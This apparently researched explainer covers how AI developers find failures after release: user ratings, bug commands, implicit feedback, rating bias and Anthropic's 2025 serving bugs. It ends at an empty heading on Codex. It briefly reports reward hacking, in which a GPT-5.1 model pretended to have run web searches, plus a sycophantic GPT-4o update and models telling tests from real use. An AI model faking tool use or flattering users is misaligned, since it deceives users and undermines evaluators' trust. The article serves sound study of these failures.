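# User reports and failures found after release as feedback for AI models

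## What feedback after release is and why it comes late

Feedback after release is what the developer of an AI model learns about its errors once people have begun to use it. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test each version before release, but the tests cover a small part of what people later ask, so some errors are found only in use. A user report is a deliberate message that something went wrong, such as a thumbs-down, a typed bug command or a complaint in a public post. Developers also learn of errors from staff, outside researchers and searches of old conversation logs. A later-found failure is any error in a released model or product that somebody discovers after release. Feedback is explicit when users give a rating or a report on purpose, and implicit when the developer infers approval or dissatisfaction from what users do next, such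 as rephrasing a request or undoing an edit.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a failure that was found later. In some conversations, the model used ChatGPT's browser tool, which is for searching the web, only to do arithmetic, and then answered as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They class it as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training in a way that the designers of the score did not intend. The answer may not look wrong, and the arithmetic may even be correct, so a user who believes the model searched has little reason to check.

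### From training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in plain terms how a developer builds and updates a chat model. The developer starts with a base model, a network that has already learned to predict the next word over a very large body of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), collecting ideal answers from people and existing models and training the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model writes answers to a prompt, a reward signal scores each answer, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

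OpenAI uses several reward signals together. They cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In the simplest form the score is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is one signal's score for the answer and each w is that signal's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correctness has weight 1 and signs of a web search have weight 0.3. A correct answer without a search scores 1.0, and the same answer after a pointless visit to the browser scores 1.3. Over many rounds of training the pointless visit becomes a habit, although nobody wanted it, because the score contains no term for whether the search was genuine.

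A grader can also fail by simply missing the error. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model plant one small error in each of a set of good answers. One planted error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it deleted every account. Another recommended the wrong software library. A second model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment on the error and once without. The researchers took the cases in which only the revision with the comment had fixed the error, and had an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers, choose between the two revisions. The judge should have chosen the corrected version every time, but it did so in 54.6% of cases when the stronger of two revising models had written the revisions.

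The figure fell to 34% on real conversations, but for those the researchers used an automated check to decide which revision had solved the problem. That check agreed only weakly with human annotators, so the 54.6% is more reliable. The experiment used the judges only to evaluate answers, not to train a model, but a developer who used such a judge's verdicts as reward would sometimes reward plausible errors.

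During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the weights that it can release or train further. It then reviews the promising ones. OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, without involving real users. Its experts also talk with the model to form a general impression of it, and other tests check safety. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of a group still using the old version. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the new version. GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, had five major updates of this kind in about a year. The April 2025 update did well on the offline evaluations and the A/B test, but it flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it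 within days.

Williams and colleagues give three reasons why tests before release miss such things. The test sets are too narrow, their questions are unrepresentative of possible requests because developers write them by hand or pick them for difficulty, and a model can often tell a test from real use. When GPT-5.2 was shown transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of those from real conversations. This shows that the tests are easy to recognise, but does not by itself show that the model behaved better in them.

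In training, every answer immediately receives its own reward. After release the scoring stops, so users learn of an error only when something depends on it. Someone who runs a database command that is missing its condition will know within minutes. A reversed comparison in a program can go unnoticed for months until an unusual input exposes it. Someone who reads an answer based on a faked search may never find anything that contradicts it.

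Researchers were trying to learn from users well before ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), which built on work by Weston in 2016 and by Li and colleagues in 2017, describes a chatbot that estimated from each reply whether its partner was satisfied and, if not, asked what it should have said instead. The replies became training examples. A bot that started from 20,000 examples of human conversation picked the right response out of 20 in 30.3% of test cases. Training on its own conversations as well raised this to 39.7%. The partners were paid crowdworkers and the bot asked on the spot, so there was almost no delay. Even so, the gain was slightly larger when the researchers retrained the bot halfway through and collected the remaining feedback from the newer version.

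### The stages of delay

Seven things have to happen before an error in a released model leads to a better one.

1. Meeting: a user receives an answer that contains the error.
2. Noticing: the user realises that something is wrong.
3. Reporting: the user tells the developer, or says so in public.
4. Recognition: the developer accepts that there is a fault.
5. Diagnosis: the developer finds the cause.
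6. Repair: the developer stops the fault in the current product, for instance by a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version.
7. Carry-over: the developer changes a later model, or a test, so that the fault does not come back.

If d₁ to d₇ are the times these take, the total delay is

D = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆ + d₇

and the first four terms make up the detection delay, the time from the error's first appearance in the released product to the developer's recognising it as a fault. The sum is exact only when the stages follow one another. Repair can run ahead of diagnosis, since a rollback does not require anyone to know the cause; OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update first and studied it afterwards. Staff who find an error themselves also shorten the path, because nobody has to wait for a user to notice and report it.

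An error that drops out at any stage produces no feedback, and a great many drop out in the early stages. Williams and colleagues, using automated graders on ChatGPT traffic, counted 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series, or about one answer in 2,800. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would meet the behaviour roughly once in 140 days if it occurred at random. Suppose that one in ten of the people who meet it notice, and that one in twenty of those report it (both fractions are invented). The developer then gets one report for every 570,000 or so answers. A sample of 700,000 turns, about the size the researchers used for one analysis, would contain some 250 cases. So someone who has the logs and knows what to search for can find a fault that looks like a single odd answer to each user.

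Common errors pose a different problem, because the developer has to tell a change from the usual level of reports. Fabricated facts turned up in 322 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns, or about one a fortnight for the same user. Reports of something that frequent will keep coming in whether or not a new release has made it worse. This can delay the developer's recognition of a problem even when users report it. In early August 2025 a number of users correctly told Anthropic that Claude's answers had got worse, though no single report could have proved it. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had persisted and become more frequent.

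### Three kinds of fault

Which steps take time depends on whether the fault is in the systems that run the model, the product around it, or the model's weights.

Anthropic's investigation found sound weights but faults in the systems that ran the models. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third, in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips, could exclude the most probable next word. No test of the checkpoint before release could have caught these bugs, because later changes to the servers introduced them.

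Serving faults are slow to recognise and diagnose because they affect only some requests. One user may complain while another sees nothing wrong, and the same prompt may fail once and then work. Fixing these faults does not require retraining the model. Anthropic corrected the routing and rolled back the other changes, leaving the underlying model unchanged. Applying the lesson to later releases also takes little work. The company added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

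In the spring of 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes, all in the product around the model. First, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to save users time. Second, it had tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. Third, it had added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests during the investigation, performance dropped by 3% on one of them.

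A product change has a date, and the developer can undo it without touching the weights, so repair is fast once the cause is known. Recognizing the problem can still be slow. The three changes reached different users at different times and together looked like a general decline. The lower reasoning default was also hard to identify as a fault because it was a deliberate trade-off and worked as Anthropic had planned. It counted as a fault only when the company accepted, after a month of complaints, that users would rather wait for better answers.

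Behaviour learned in training is the hardest of the three to remove, because it is in the weights. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose the newer one's improvements, suppress the behaviour with an instruction in the system prompt, or train again. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trivial example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first noticed this in November 2025, when complaints about an overfamiliar tone led it to check for verbal tics, but it did not find the level alarming. A bigger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted a second analysis, which pointed to a reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin"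 above answers to the same problem without them.

The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit had also spread to answers outside that style. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and staff noticed goblins in the new model as soon as they tested it. The company resorted to an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, against mentioning them. The schedule of training runs adds to the delay with this kind of fault, because if the cause is found just after a run has begun, the fix may have to wait for the next model.

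Calculator hacking reached the last stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, about four months after GPT-5.1 came out, lists it among the behaviours the company checked before release. For the check, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write new final answers, and counted the misbehaviour in them. Williams and colleagues later used an improved version of this method to forecast rates in live traffic, and they settled the forecast after the release but before looking at the outcome. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns. Although OpenAI already had a name and a test for the fault, the true rate was 35.2, which was 21 times the forecast and more than three times GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. The researchers blame the miss mainly on differences between their simulation and the live product.

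## How developers collect reports and other signs of failure

A developer can search its logs for a fault such as calculator hacking only after something has alerted it to the fault. That first sign is much more useful when it identifies a particular answer, as a thumbs-down does. If a post complains only that the model feels worse this week, the developer has to find an example itself.

### Thumbs buttons

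A thumbs button can record very little. In GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a design for the software company's AI assistant, each rating adds only the thumb's direction and the time to the data GitLab already collects about a chat. In the version of Copilot built into Microsoft's office programs, clicking a thumb opens a pane that asks what the user liked or what went wrong. Users' ratings of Claude come with the conversation up to the rated message, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how chatbots can distort users' beliefs and decisions, could analyse every turn of it.

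Few users rate the answers they get. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers at Google who had each used the company's internal coding assistant more than ten times between 10 March and 11 May 2025. In that period they sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations, and rated about 200 answers (0.6%) in 120 conversations (2%). The researchers attributed this to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. No comparable figure seems to be public for ChatGPT, Claude or any other consumer chatbot, and Google's may not apply to them because it comes from professionals using a tool at work.

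Some users cannot choose to send feedback, because an employer's IT department can turn it off in Microsoft's office programs for everyone at that workplace. More broadly, *Constraining Participation* (2024), a critique of feedback features in chatbot interfaces, argues that companies should spend less effort on fitting answers to users' preferences and more on a dialogue with different sections of the public about what language models are for. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer, so it gives nobody a way to object that the chatbot should not be doing this kind of work. It also gives no say to people who are affected by an answer but did not ask for it.

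### Bug and feedback commands

Coding tools let users report a fault by typing a command, such as /bug in Claude Code or /feedback in Codex. OpenAI rebuilt the Codex command in October 2025, when public complaints about the tool were growing. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), the user chooses between "bug", "good result", "bad result" and "other" and can add a description. OpenAI can then trace the reported conversation through its systems to the hardware that produced the answer.

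That link helps engineers trace serving faults. If most complaints about garbled text come from one type of chip, the engineers know where to start. But the method needs a lot of reports. If 100 reports arrive in a day and the company runs 20 combinations of server cluster and hardware, each combination gets about five, which is too few to tell a faulty machine from an unlucky day. This is why OpenAI also planned to publicise the command, so that it would get enough reports to spot an anomaly in any cluster or type of hardware.

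These reports come only from programmers who know about the commands and think the fault is worth describing. Those who just try again or switch to another model leave no report.

### What users say next

Users who never click a feedback button often tell the model that it has got something wrong. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such messages into five types. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. The researcher excluded those that were offensive or not in English and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. In each of the table's invented examples, the model has just told the user that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

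| Type of feedback | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Which city does Australia's government sit in?" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, it's Canberra." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure? Is it really Sydney?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Corrections are the most useful kind of feedback to a developer because they contain the answer the user wanted. Rephrased questions are harder to spot because the user doesn't mention the previous answer, so only someone who reads the whole conversation will see that the user is repeating a question. Praise is easy to recognise but can mislead, because a user who believes that Australia's capital is Sydney may thank the model for saying so.

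The researchers left out users who ignore an error and carry on, because nobody can identify those cases without first finding the error. Such cases seem to be common. Earlier annotators marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback in 100 conversations with the 2019 chatbot that asked its partners for corrections.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, made a fuller count. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, of which 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, a collection whose users had free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. Two of the researchers labelled about half the conversations independently and agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback. (Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70.)

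Feedback appeared as early as the second user message, in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. The researchers report that feedback makes up more than half of users' messages in later turns. Their table gives much higher shares from the fifth message onwards, but its counts do not add up to the stated totals, so "more than half" is the safer figure. It describes only long conversations, since someone who asks one question and leaves has no later turn in which to comment.

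Praise was rare in every set of conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a study of training on user conversations, found that it made up 1.25% of user messages, and attributed this to satisfied users often just ending the chat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reason that correcting a model helps the user get a better answer, while thanking it gains them nothing. A developer cannot infer much from a conversation ending, because users who have given up also leave.

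Many messages counted as negative feedback don't point to an error. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot, which may be a complaint or just the next step in the work. Other messages express a personal preference, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. For their 2026 experiments on LLM judges, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each piece of feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model decided that 47.9% of the pieces would, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1% of them. So a developer could learn something about the answer in general from about half of this feedback, and mainly about one user's wishes from the rest.

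### Finding feedback automatically

No company can read millions of conversations by hand, so researchers use language models to find feedback in them. They measure how well this works by precision, the share of flagged passages that contain feedback, and recall, the share of all feedback that gets flagged. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2024 method flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled conversations, of which 58 were correct, so its precision was 43%. The conversations contained 101 real cases, so its recall was about 57%.

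Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On short excerpts, its precision was 100% and its recall 69.2%, but the precision figure is uninformative because every excerpt ended with a message that contained feedback, so the model could not flag one wrongly. When it had to label every message in whole conversations, which is what a developer would need, precision was 61.1% and recall 35.9%. At those rates, if 600 of 1,000 messages contained feedback, the model would find about 215 of them, miss 385, and flag another 137 that contained none.

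A tool this weak can still collect examples for engineers to read, since nearly two in three of the messages it flags will be relevant. It is much less suitable for measuring whether a new release is worse than the last, because a change in how users phrase their complaints could alter the number of flagged messages even if the error rate stayed the same.

Nam and colleagues looked for a simpler signal, the mood of the programmer's next message. They first removed pasted error logs, which their model tended to mistake for anger, and the model then scored each message from extremely negative to extremely positive. It classed about 7% of all messages as negative and 1% as positive, which gave the team some 13 times as many signals as the thumbs buttons. Two of the researchers labelled 50 messages from each category themselves, and the model's labels matched theirs in 75% of cases. The user's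 mood doesn't reliably show whether the answer was right, because a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer they do not understand or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

Microsoft uses written feedback of this kind for the web version of Copilot. Microsoft says a model extracts users' comments about being satisfied or dissatisfied from their conversations, condenses the comments into a scoring guide, and uses the guide to rate other conversations. To test the ratings, Microsoft used conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, with identifying details removed. It reported that its method did better than the alternatives it tried. Because the test covers only users who click, it doesn't show whether the ratings match the views of other users.

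### What users do with an answer

Most of the data developers collect comes from users' behaviour, such as accepting a suggested line of code, undoing an edit or asking for a new answer. Everyone who uses the product provides this data without extra effort, so the developer does not depend on the few who choose to comment. The acceptance rate, which is the share of suggested lines that programmers accept, has proved useful for code completion. It works less well for chat, where there is often nothing to accept.

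Developers also can't tell from behaviour alone why a user acted. Someone may undo an edit because it was wrong or because they changed their mind. A kept edit that contains a mistake counts as a success until somebody notices, and by then the developer may be unable to connect the repair with the original answer. Some companies still train their models on these signals, including Cursor, which makes a code editor.

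Users who stop coming back can be another sign of failure. Nam and colleagues compared each programmer's average mood over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the next four. Those who returned had been slightly less negative, but the correlation was only 0.15. A drop in returning users appears late and doesn't show engineers which answers to examine.

### Whose feedback it is

People who give feedback differ from those who do not, and this can distort the result badly. Let q be the share of answers that satisfy users, a the chance that a satisfied user clicks a thumb, and b the chance that a dissatisfied one does. The share of thumbs that point up is

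p = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

and it equals q only when a and b are the same. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, mention a product for which ratings suggested 34% quality when the true figure was 83%. If the bias were the same for every topic, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely to click. The example comes from an earlier filing by the two researchers, who work at the technology company Cisco, so it is not independent evidence.

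Claude's ratings look very different. In *Who's in Charge?*, 79.8% of a sample of 563,612 ratings from October 2024 to November 2025 were positive. The share of all Claude's answers that satisfied users could be higher or lower, depending on who leaves ratings. It would be about 92% if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and about 57% if satisfied users were three times as likely. The positive share of ratings also rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, but the researchers warn that trends in this data may reflect changes in who gives feedback as well as in the conversations.

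Ratings alone cannot determine the quality of a model's responses on a topic. A developer can observe the share of conversations that get a thumbs-up, qa, and the share that get a thumbs-down, (1 − q)b, where q is the share that satisfied the user, and a and b are the chances that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. That gives two equations with three unknowns. Morandi and Viswanathan add a rough estimate of how readily users rate, then weight each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. In their test, which simulated biased ratings on a public dataset, the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points and the corrected estimate missed by 4 to 13. Similar models without that rough estimate missed by 22 to 33 points. The correction therefore depends on what the developer already knows about its raters, and the researchers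 have yet to show that it works on ratings from real people.

Written feedback is also biased. Liu and colleagues scored 6,000 user messages for toxicity with Perspective API and found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. When they read examples, they saw that users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts that drew praise were also the worst written. Many came from people trying to get around the model's safety rules, who used praise to encourage it.

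In WildChat, by contrast, the prompts that drew praise were of the highest quality, perhaps because people with a clear and difficult request were pleased to see it answered well. The two datasets probably differ because visitors to the LMSYS site had come to test chatbots, while WildChat's users mostly had everyday tasks. Neither group is a random sample of the people who use a commercial product.

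### Staff, forums and outsiders

Employees who use their company's product know whom to tell about a fault and can share the whole conversation. However, their setup may differ from the public's, so a fault that affects customers may not affect them. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's team saw no immediate evidence that Codex had declined, either in their own use or in the main product statistics, while complaints outside the company were increasing. OpenAI responded by moving all its employees to the same setup as its customers during the investigation.

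Public forums are open to anyone and show the developer that different people are having the same experience, but they contain little an engineer can use. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, the first user wrote that the model had stopped following instructions, but admitted having no solid evidence. Others agreed, though some of them were describing a different problem, in which Codex became slow or stuck. Someone replied that OpenAI had recently released a fix, without specifying for what, and several users answered that nothing had changed. Support staff then asked them to reproduce the problem in a new chat, send /feedback and email the session's identifier, because staff could not collect such details in public. Users therefore had to report the problem again through another channel, and the complaints of those who did not went no further.

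Outside researchers usually bring better evidence. Anthropic invites developers and researchers to send in their own tests of model quality, which can give the company a repeatable measurement, unlike a forum post. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a fault privately under published rules. Bounties come from computer security, where a finder can normally demonstrate a flaw on request, and they suit wrong answers less well. The programme that OpenAI opened in April 2023 paid for security flaws in its systems but not for problems with the content of a model's answers. Anthropic's programme of August 2024 did cover the behaviour of its models, but it was looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting round the safety rules on many subjects at once. An ordinary user who reports a fabricated fact would not be paid under rules like these.

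Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect cases in which AI systems have caused harm or nearly done so. They rely heavily on news coverage, so they cover failures at many companies, including those that publish nothing themselves, but tend to miss cases that aren't serious or strange enough to attract a journalist. Entries also seldom contain the information a developer would need to reproduce the fault.

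### Conversations that nobody reported

Developers have far more conversations than users report, but their staff may not be allowed to read them. Anthropic's internal controls limit how and when engineers can see users' conversations with Claude, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. During the serving faults of August 2025, these controls stopped engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Reporting a conversation with a thumbs-down or the /bug command therefore gives engineers easier access to it. Anthropic has promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening these privacy protections.

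Developers can get round this limit by having software read the conversations. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025 with Clio, a tool built for this purpose. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. A larger one graded the rest and described the relevant behaviour, and the system then grouped similar descriptions and summarised them without quoting anyone at length. On a test set, the larger model's grades on a four-level scale were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

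This method can show how common a pattern is and roughly what it looks like. But an engineer tracing a bug needs the exact request and answer, which a summary written to protect the user leaves out. The researchers also had to decide in advance which behaviour the models should grade, so the method would not have caught a fault nobody had thought of.

Developers may no longer have old conversations. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time and rated ones for longer, so the same researchers had to use rated conversations to study changes over 14 months. When a developer recognises a fault late and wants to know when it began, the remaining evidence may come mostly from the small group of users who rated their conversations.

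## How scattered complaints are traced to a fault

When users complain that a model has got worse, engineers have to find the cause. They group the reports, reproduce the failure, look for a software version, server or type of chip that the failing requests have in common, and test each suspected change by removing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in the second half of 2025. Anthropic found three bugs behind the complaints about Claude, while OpenAI found several small problems in Codex and no large one.

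### Narrowing down the cause

Specific symptoms are much more useful than vague ones. A few reports of Thai characters in English answers are enough to show that something is broken, because ordinary variation doesn't produce them. A report that the model seems less intelligent fits almost any cause, and a thousand such reports may come from several unrelated problems.

Engineers who have the conversation can send the same request again and see whether it fails. If a fault affects a share s of requests at random, the chance of meeting it at least once in n attempts is

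1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, an engineer needs about 370 attempts for a 95% chance of encountering it, compared with 18 if it affects 16%. The engineer must also recognise a bad answer, which is difficult if the model's normal answers to that request vary in quality.

Comparing groups of requests makes it easier to see a fault that affects only a few of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working servers get 80% of test questions right, faulty ones get 70%, and 0.8% of requests go to the faulty ones. The overall score falls from 80% to 79.92%, which nobody would notice on a test of 1,000 questions because chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. An engineer who sends all 1,000 questions to the faulty servers will see a drop of about ten points, but this only works if the engineer already suspects those servers.

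To confirm that a suspected change caused a fault, engineers run the same tests with and without that one change, a method called ablation. Anthropic used it to find that its instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short was doing harm, according to InfoQ (2026). When there is a long list of changes in order of date, engineers can undo the later half, test again, and keep halving whichever part contains the fault. Seven tests are enough for 100 changes. Halving assumes a single fault. If two overlap, complaints continue after engineers remove the first, and they may wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

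### Anthropic's three faults

The first of the Claude faults began on 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing these servers for conversations of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). At first, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routine traffic change of 29 August sent many more to these servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August.

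The share of users affected was larger. About 30% of the Claude Code users who sent requests in this period had at least one message misrouted. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The chances were not independent, though, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

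The second fault corrupted the models' output. On 25 August Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its servers that use Google's chips, and a feature meant to speed up the models began to give high probabilities to tokens that should hardly ever appear. A question asked in English might get an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and programmers found obvious syntax errors in the code the models wrote.

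Anthropic did not immediately see the full extent of this fault. It first announced that Claude Opus 4.1 had had a problem for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August, and blamed an update to the software that runs the model. It then found the same problem in Opus 4, according to a notice quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The models and dates match those Anthropic later gave for the corrupted characters. The corruption continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when the company rolled back the change.

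The third fault could drop the most likely next token. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, then picks at random among the most likely, ignoring those that make up the last 1% or 0.1% of the total probability. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that on Google's chips the most likely token was sometimes dropped when the model was set to always choose it, and had added a workaround.

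In August 2025 the engineers found what they thought was the cause. The software handled some probabilities as 16-bit numbers and others as more precise 32-bit numbers. Hypothetical probabilities of 0.3004 and 0.3001, for example, round to the same number in the 16-bit format but remain different in the 32-bit one. As a result, two steps of the calculation could rank different tokens as the most probable. The engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

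The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used a shortcut that was meant to make only slight errors, and only on improbable ones. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that the chips process together), it returned completely wrong results. Its behaviour could also change when engineers switched on debugging tools. They eventually produced a small program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and sent it to the engineers who had developed the shortcut.

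Anthropic first saw this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It then noticed that user complaints about Opus 3, an older model, matched the same bug, and rolled back the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the failure on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but rolled back the change anyway.

| Fault | When | Claude models | Share of requests |
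|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September; the fix reached every platform by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted characters | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Likeliest word dropped | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) to 12 September | Haiku 3.5 confirmed; Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected | Not published |

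### Why Anthropic missed them

Before a change goes live, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model by hand, and releases the change to a small group of users. Anthropic says these checks missed the faults partly because the bugs overlapped and each caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to any one cause. The tests were also too noisy. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, or even 16%, normal variation in test scores can easily hide a drop in quality.

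Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a stray character in a program might cause an error message, which Claude reads before fixing the program. A test that checks only the finished program would record a success, even though a user would have seen the error and waited for the fix. The company's privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the real conversations where they could have looked for such episodes.

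Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change was a standard one. Reversing it would have reduced complaints but left the routing error of 5 August in place. An engineer who looked only at what changed just before the jump would have missed this original bug, which was introduced more than three weeks earlier.

Anthropic has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also plans to run tests continuously on the systems customers use, which should help with faults like the routing error.

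### What users doubted

Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions speculation that the company was throttling the model or had quietly changed it. In *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a subscriber pointed out that Anthropic had tightened its usage limits on 28 August, while quality was degraded, and demanded the change logs, routing percentages and exact release times. Anthropic denied this in September, first on its status page and then in the postmortem, where it wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

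Outsiders cannot check that denial, but parts of the explanation are persuasive. Secretly switching to a cheaper model would be expected to produce weaker answers, not Thai words in English ones. The compiler fault involved outside engineers, and Anthropic published code and technical details that specialists can examine. Users did have a point about efficiency, since two of the three faults arose in features meant to make Claude run faster. The explanation of the routing fault depends more on Anthropic's word. The company has not explained why servers set up for long conversations gave worse answers to short ones. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on Anthropic's postmortem guessed that these servers stored the conversation in some compressed form.

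People in that thread also argued about the scale of the problem. One thought it much smaller than the complaints had suggested, since 70% of Claude Code users had no misrouted messages and many of the rest may have had only one. Another replied that bad answers for 30% of users were a huge bug. A third suspected that the total used to calculate the 30% included people who had stopped using their subscriptions, which would make the share among active users higher. The postmortem now says that it counts only users who made requests in the period, which rules this out. Anthropic has not published how many bad answers each user received, which would settle most of the argument, or what share of users the other two faults affected.

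Customers can measure a service's availability and speed, but they have no agreed measure of the quality of its answers. One commenter on the postmortem concluded that business customers could not prove a decline or hold the company to account for one. In *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), a thread about the company's earlier notice, another user asked how engineers could even start to fix "reports of degraded quality" and how they would know when they had finished.

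A fix for a specific fault is fairly easy to confirm, as engineers can check that foreign characters have stopped appearing. It is harder to confirm that general complaints have been resolved. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in a status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. The only fault it eventually confirmed in that model was the corrupted text of 25 to 28 August. The subscriber who had asked for change logs had a different complaint, that Opus 4.1 lost track of a 7,000-word document after the first 2,000 words. None of the three bugs obviously explains this. It may have been a fault that nobody found, or an ordinary failure that he noticed more because he already believed the model had declined.

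Anthropic met some of his demands eight days later, when it published dates, causes and some percentages. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, a series of posts summarising the report, Kellogg (2025) appreciated the detail but called it "the minimum level of transparency".

### OpenAI's Codex investigation

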